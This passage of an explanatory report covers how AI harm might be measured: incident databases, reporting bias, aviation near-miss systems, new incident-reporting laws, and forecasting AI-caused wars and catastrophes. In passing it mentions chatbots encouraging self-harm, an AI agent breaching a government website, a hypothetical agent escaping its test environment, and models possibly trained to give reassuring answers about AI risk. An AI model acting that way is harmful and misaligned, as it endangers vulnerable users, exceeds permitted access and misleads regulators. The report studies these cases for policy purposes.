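| OECD monitor | About 19,533 on 2 December 2026 | Incidents and hazards in the news |
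| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 from January 2016 to early September 2026 | Incidents from three databases after merging |

The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* was 18,935 on 12 November and is rising by about 30 a day. But many entries involve no harm. In the spring, 37 per cent were hazards rather than incidents. On 1 December, the monitor added both a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could cause asset prices to collapse. A year of gloomy forecasts could therefore raise the total even if AI hurt nobody.

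The AI Incident Database has the opposite weakness, because its growth depends on what a few people decide to look for. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that the 148 records added from May to July include a cluster from Kosovo because he had noticed election fakes there and searched back through local coverage. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

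Each record also counts once, whatever its severity. A target to halve the number of records would give equal weight to the strike on the school in Minab (record 1492) and a name-reading system that reportedly skipped some graduates and announced others wrongly at a college ceremony in Arizona (record 1503).

Companies could fill some of the gaps by disclosing incidents, but they rarely do. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing. The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and harm to other people may never cost a company enough to matter to its investors.

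### When reports rise and incidents fall

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This looks like a 55 per cent increase in harm, but a count of reports depends on two things:

reports = true incidents × share reported

Suppose the true number of incidents falls from 1,000 to 800 while the share reported rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Reports then rise from 100 to 160, an increase of 60 per cent, even though incidents have fallen by a fifth.

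Something similar could be happening in the real figures. If the database captured 5 per cent of incidents in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, the true numbers would be about 4,660 and 4,525, a slight fall. Nobody knows the real shares, or even whether they are rising. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI leads to more reports, but journalists also lose interest in failures that have become routine, and the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, harm is growing faster than the count. The database also keeps adding incidents from past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes, so the baseline for any target would change.

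Some compilers of incident data rule out this use. The unsupported uses listed in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, include estimating how common failures are and ranking companies.

Even a complete count would leave out how much people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use for conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the act or failed to discourage it. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of how many people used chatbots.

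| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of harmful responses grew. As with disaster deaths, whether this is progress depends on whether the target is a rate or a total.

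The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But when Mengesha and colleagues counted the cases described in each record, the total rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two of the 2025 records summarised problems affecting huge numbers of people.

Their own estimate is also fragile. They assumed other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and they relied on OpenAI's assessment of its own chatbot's responses. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave only a 59 per cent probability to their conclusion that use was rising while harm per conversation fell. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they judged the evidence too weak to identify a trend.

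### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 an airline crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same kind of mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

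The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names and alerts others to the danger. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

Near misses are a useful proxy for accidents because they are more common. A fall from 100 near misses to 60 is unlikely to be luck, whereas a fall from one crash to none could easily be. But the near misses have to share causes with the accidents they stand in for. Halving the number of embarrassing answers a chatbot gives may do nothing to prevent an AI agent from breaking out of its test environment.

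More reports can be good news in this system, because pilots report their mistakes only if they believe that someone will use the reports and nobody will punish them. If reports of minor errors double while crashes, which nobody can hide, stay level or fall, the most likely explanation is that pilots are reporting a larger share of their errors. If crashes rise too, flying has probably become more dangerous. Few AI outcomes are as hard to hide as a plane crash, so these two explanations are harder to tell apart for AI.

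It also lacks aviation's protection for people who report. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes near-miss records in healthcare AI and content moderation as less standardised than aviation's. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies avoid keeping detailed records of harm because people suing the companies could obtain them. He suggests that governments start with security incidents, since companies and officials already have routines for sharing information about software flaws.

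### What reporting duties would add

New laws will make some companies report whether they want to or not.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies responsible for high-risk systems, and developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | No duty to publish the reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | A yearly summary without company names, from 2027 |
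| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No duty to publish the reports |

These duties should produce better data than news coverage. Each law defines an incident in advance, and covered companies must report failures that no journalist would hear about. The definitions also include events that have not yet caused harm. The American laws cover some security breaches and losses of control over a model, so they could provide limited near-miss reporting.

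But these laws cover only a small part of the problem. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two state laws apply to only a handful of developers and that the EU's definition leaves out many harms most people would consider serious. European reports will also go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine them. More countries may introduce reporting requirements. In November 2026, Australia announced an AI regulator with powers to require rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website.

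The first few years of data will be especially easy to misread, because reports will probably rise as companies learn what the law requires. If a government promised to halve the number of reports, enforcing the law would make that target harder to meet. It could instead penalise companies for failing to report, and use the early years to find out what share of incidents the reports capture.

The two-list method for estimating undetected treaty violations could help estimate the share of incidents that companies report. The estimate would be the fraction of incidents found independently by journalists that also appear in the companies' reports. It would probably be too high, because a company is more likely to report an incident that journalists already know about.

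## Can forecasts serve as the measure?

Since nobody can build a surrogate index for wars caused by AI, a government might use forecasts instead. It could ask skilled forecasters every year how likely such a war is, and judge its policies by whether the probability falls.

The main advantage of forecasts is speed. At the rate assumed earlier, counting wars would take about 114 years to show that governance had halved the risk. Forecasters could lower their estimates within days of a policy's announcement, although this helps only if they can tell which policies work.

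### Did the United States invade Venezuela?

A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event has happened. A dispute in January 2026 on Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events, shows how important these rules are. A Polymarket contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 5 cents implies a probability of roughly 5 per cent.

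Early on 3 January, US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, from his compound in Caracas. The raid killed 75 people, according to Quartz, and President Trump said the United States would "run" the country. People had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela.

Polymarket ruled that a mission to capture one man was not an invasion, because the contract required "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The odds of an invasion fell below 5 per cent. Newser's *Betting Market* reports that some traders accused Polymarket of changing the criteria. A related contract about US forces in Venezuela resolved as "yes".

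The two sides mostly agreed about what the soldiers had done but disagreed about the words "intended" and "control". "Intended" depends on a government's state of mind, and "control" could mean holding a building for an hour or a province for a year. The contract relied on "a consensus of credible sources", according to a report quoted on Slashdot, which helps little when the sources use a word loosely. UCDP might count the raid as an armed conflict, since 75 deaths is well above its threshold of 25.

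### Criteria for a war caused by AI

A forecasting question about wars caused by AI would have to specify everything the slogan leaves undefined. Here is a plausible first draft of such a question, with its weak points.

| Part | Draft rule | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Period | The war begins between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036 | A clash in December 2036 may not become a war until 2037 |
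| War | UCDP records a conflict between states with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year | UCDP may leave out a missile exchange after a false alarm |
| AI | A machine-learning system produced a warning, a recommendation or an attack | By 2036 most military software may use machine learning |
| Cause | Without that output, the war would probably not have begun within a year | AI could raise the risk of war by half without ever passing this test |
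| Judges | At least three of five independent experts agree | Forecasters have to predict the experts as well as the war |
| Evidence | It must be public by the end of 2038, or the answer is "no" | Governments can prevent a "yes" by keeping records secret |

The rule on evidence is the biggest problem with using forecasts as the measure, because a war counts only if proof that AI caused it becomes public in time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI-caused war in the period, and a 20 per cent chance that proof of such a war would become public in time. The best forecast is then 2 per cent. If greater government secrecy halves the chance of proof, the best forecast falls to 1 per cent, even though war is just as likely.

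The judges could instead estimate the probability that AI was necessary for the war. If they settled on 30 per cent, the question would resolve as 0.3 instead of "no". This would give some weight to wars that fail the "more likely than not" test. But when the evidence was secret, the judges would be guessing, and forecasters would be predicting their guess.

Even carefully written criteria can exclude an event that many people would want to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, includes a question about when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both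 models.

### How to score a forecast

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the result into a number. The most common one is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 30 per cent scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions.

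The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the true probability is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is zero only if f equals p. For an event with a 30 per cent chance, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for a forecast of zero.

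This also makes it possible to compare forecasters without knowing the true probabilities. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that the first term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. So over enough questions, the difference between two people's scores shows whose probabilities were closer to the truth.

### Why rare events need so many questions

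"Enough" can be a very large number. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of a series of events, and another gives 0.1 per cent. Every time an event doesn't happen, the evidence shifts slightly towards the second forecaster, by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. To reach odds of 20 to 1, we need:

(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 20

Taking logarithms gives n = 331, so it takes about 330 independent events that do not happen. If each event is a war caused by AI in a given year, that means about 330 years without one. For forecasts of 60 and 30 per cent, six events that do not happen would be enough.

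Odds of 20 to 1 also require that none of the 330 events happens. Even if the forecaster who said 0.1 per cent is right, there is a 28 per cent chance that at least one will, and a single one would cut the odds to about 2 to 1.

Forecasting many pairs of countries at once would provide more events per year. With 33 pairs, collecting 330 events would take only ten years. But if the same company supplied warning software to all of them, one fault could affect every pair, and the events would no longer be independent.

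The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to get small probabilities right. If the true chance is 1 per cent, a forecast of 0.1 per cent worsens the expected score by only 0.009², or 0.000081. If each point were worth $10,000, the mistake would cost 81 cents. A logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, penalises such mistakes more heavily. However, no scoring rule can motivate people to forecast a war if nobody would be left afterwards to pay them.

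### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Nobody can check these forecasts directly, so the best alternative is to look at how the same people did on other questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. About half were experts on various risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

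The groups disagreed most about AI. The table compares their median forecasts, as given by Hadshar, with two newer sets. All concern a catastrophe caused by AI that kills about a tenth of humanity or more, though the exact wording varies.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
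| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's current project, a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent, so they are not always less worried than the experts.

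The AI models' figures come from a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced in September. The dashboard is probably the closest existing example of what this section proposes. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 per cent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

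AI models are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best forecasting bots, but the margin wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't show which of the models, if any, is right about 2050.

### What later scoring showed

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

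The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, which gives little reason to trust the experts' higher risk estimates more. Both were too optimistic about green technology. People's accuracy on these questions also had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the scores can't settle the dispute about AI.

For questions about the distant future, the tournament gave forecasters credit for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk, but superforecasters had an advantage because they were better at predicting each other. They are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts, so a high score may show that someone knows the group well without showing that the group is right.

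Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Benjamin Todd listed his own mistakes, including a prediction that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

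Forecasts over shorter periods have often been better. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median survey prediction for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The same survey's prediction for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

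Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities may also underestimate the chance of war, though that depends on governments too. During the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent. In the survey, they put it at 1 per cent if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. By their own reasoning, faster progress should raise their estimates of the danger.

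Forecasters' record on technology may also be a poor guide to their record on politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a well-known set of predictions about AI and argues that the technical ones mostly held up, while the political and geopolitical ones mostly didn't. More encouragingly, a study of about a million resolved questions found that forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

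### If the treaty is signed

To judge a policy, a government would need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of war if countries sign a treaty and the chance if they don't. The difference between these two chances is not always the treaty's effect. The following example shows why, using 1,000 possible futures in which the treaty does nothing.

| | Treaty signed | Treaty not signed |
|---|---|---|
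| Good relations, 1% risk of war | 400 futures, 4 wars | 100 futures, 1 war |
| Bad relations, 9% risk of war | 100 futures, 9 wars | 400 futures, 36 wars |
| Total | 13 wars in 500 (2.6%) | 37 wars in 500 (7.4%) |

A perfect forecaster would put the chance of war at 2.6 per cent with the treaty and 7.4 per cent without it. The treaty appears to prevent almost two-thirds of wars, but only because countries on good terms are more likely to sign. The bias can also make a treaty look less effective than it is, if frightened governments sign during a crisis.

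The median expert on the panel gave a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1 per cent if it is slow. These forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because a world with slow progress might also have, for example, stricter governments or a weaker economy.

One solution is to ask for forecasts under more detailed conditions. In the table, the risk under good relations is 1 per cent with or without the treaty, so separate forecasts for good and bad relations would show that the treaty has no effect. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable with AI. This approach works only if the list includes the conditions that matter.

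It is also unclear how well AI can answer such questions. About a year ago the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now testing models on *Freeciv*, a strategy game. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which is impossible with a real treaty.

Conditional forecasts are even harder to score than ordinary ones. If countries don't sign a treaty, nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened under it. If each proposed treaty had a one-in-20 chance of being signed, forecasters would need to answer about 6,600 questions to get the 330 events in the earlier calculation.

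Choosing policies by forecast can also reward traders for steering a government towards the worse policy. Suppose a government promises to adopt whichever of two policies has the lower forecast risk of war. The market forecast is 4 per cent for policy A, which is correct, and 20 per cent for policy B, whose true risk is 5 per cent. A trader who knows this gains nothing by correcting B to 5 per cent, because the government will still choose A and cancel all bets on B. But if she pushes B down to 3.9 per cent, the government adopts the more dangerous policy and she gets paid for most of the correction.

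*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof that this kind of manipulation can be profitable even for a trader who doesn't care which policy wins. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes how to remedy this by choosing partly at random, so that every policy has some chance of adoption, and adjusting the payouts to match. A government could do this for audits of hospital software, but it is hard to imagine one doing it for an arms treaty.

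### When the forecast becomes the target

Officials who had promised to halve a forecast could try to change the forecasters instead of reducing the danger. In the earlier table, AI experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 fell by more than half, from 12 per cent in 2022 to 5 per cent in 2026. But the two estimates came from different experts answering differently worded questions, and AI became far more powerful in between.

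The AI dashboard has a similar weakness, because it uses the four highest-scoring models that qualify, and these will change as companies release new ones. If a model like GPT-6 Astra were replaced by one with estimates like Opus 5's, the median could fall without any change in the world. The institute could run the old and new models side by side for a few months to measure the difference. A company might also train its models to give reassuring answers about AI, since the forecasts would affect how governments regulate it.

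Forecasts can also depend on the format in which people answer. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it in those groups.

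Prediction markets avoid some of these problems, because anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it. But prices can stay wrong for a long time. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers made random trades in 817 markets. The effects had partly faded after 60 days but were still visible. Markets with more traders were harder to move. A market on a war that may not happen for ten years would probably have few traders, because they would have to wait so long for their money.

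A market may also reward people for secret knowledge. Hours before Trump announced Maduro's capture, someone with what seemed to be a new account bet $30,000 that Maduro would lose power and made about $437,000, according to Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026). If the bettor was an insider, the bet moved the price closer to the truth, but only hours before the announcement. The same market would give an official who could help start a war a reason to do so.

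Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. If diplomats step in because of a 20 per cent forecast and prevent a war, the forecaster gets a worse Brier score than someone who said 1 per cent. A high forecast could instead lead both sides to mobilise. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that people can start treating a market's price as an authority before the market is good enough to deserve it.

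### What forecasts do well

Forecasts are more useful for deciding what a government should do than for judging whether it has succeeded. They can warn of harm before it occurs. Forecasters can also answer questions that resolve within a year, such as whether a model will pass a certain hacking test or whether a military will report a false alarm from an AI system. The outcomes soon show which forecasters are accurate, although those who are good at short-term questions may still be wrong about war.

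The reasons behind a forecast can be more useful than the probability. In the 2026 survey, both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters wrote that rapid AI progress would leave governments less time to adapt. The two groups disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. A government can prepare those rules in advance, whichever group is right about the probability.

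Forecasters can also compare policies before any results exist. In a study of AI and biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain abilities. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell back to about 0.4 per cent.

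Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute used forecasts to look for the policies that would most reduce the risk from AI. Researchers also asked experts and superforecasters about a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, in work the Belfer Center presented at Harvard. The researchers offered forecasting as a complement to wargames and formal models.

Comparisons like these can hold even if some of the probabilities are wrong. If the experts' figures for epidemics are all ten times too high, the safeguards still remove almost three-quarters of the risk. The comparison fails if the experts are wrong about the safeguards, for instance if they overlooked an easy way to get DNA without screening. Other experts can look for that kind of mistake in the original experts' written reasons long before an epidemic.
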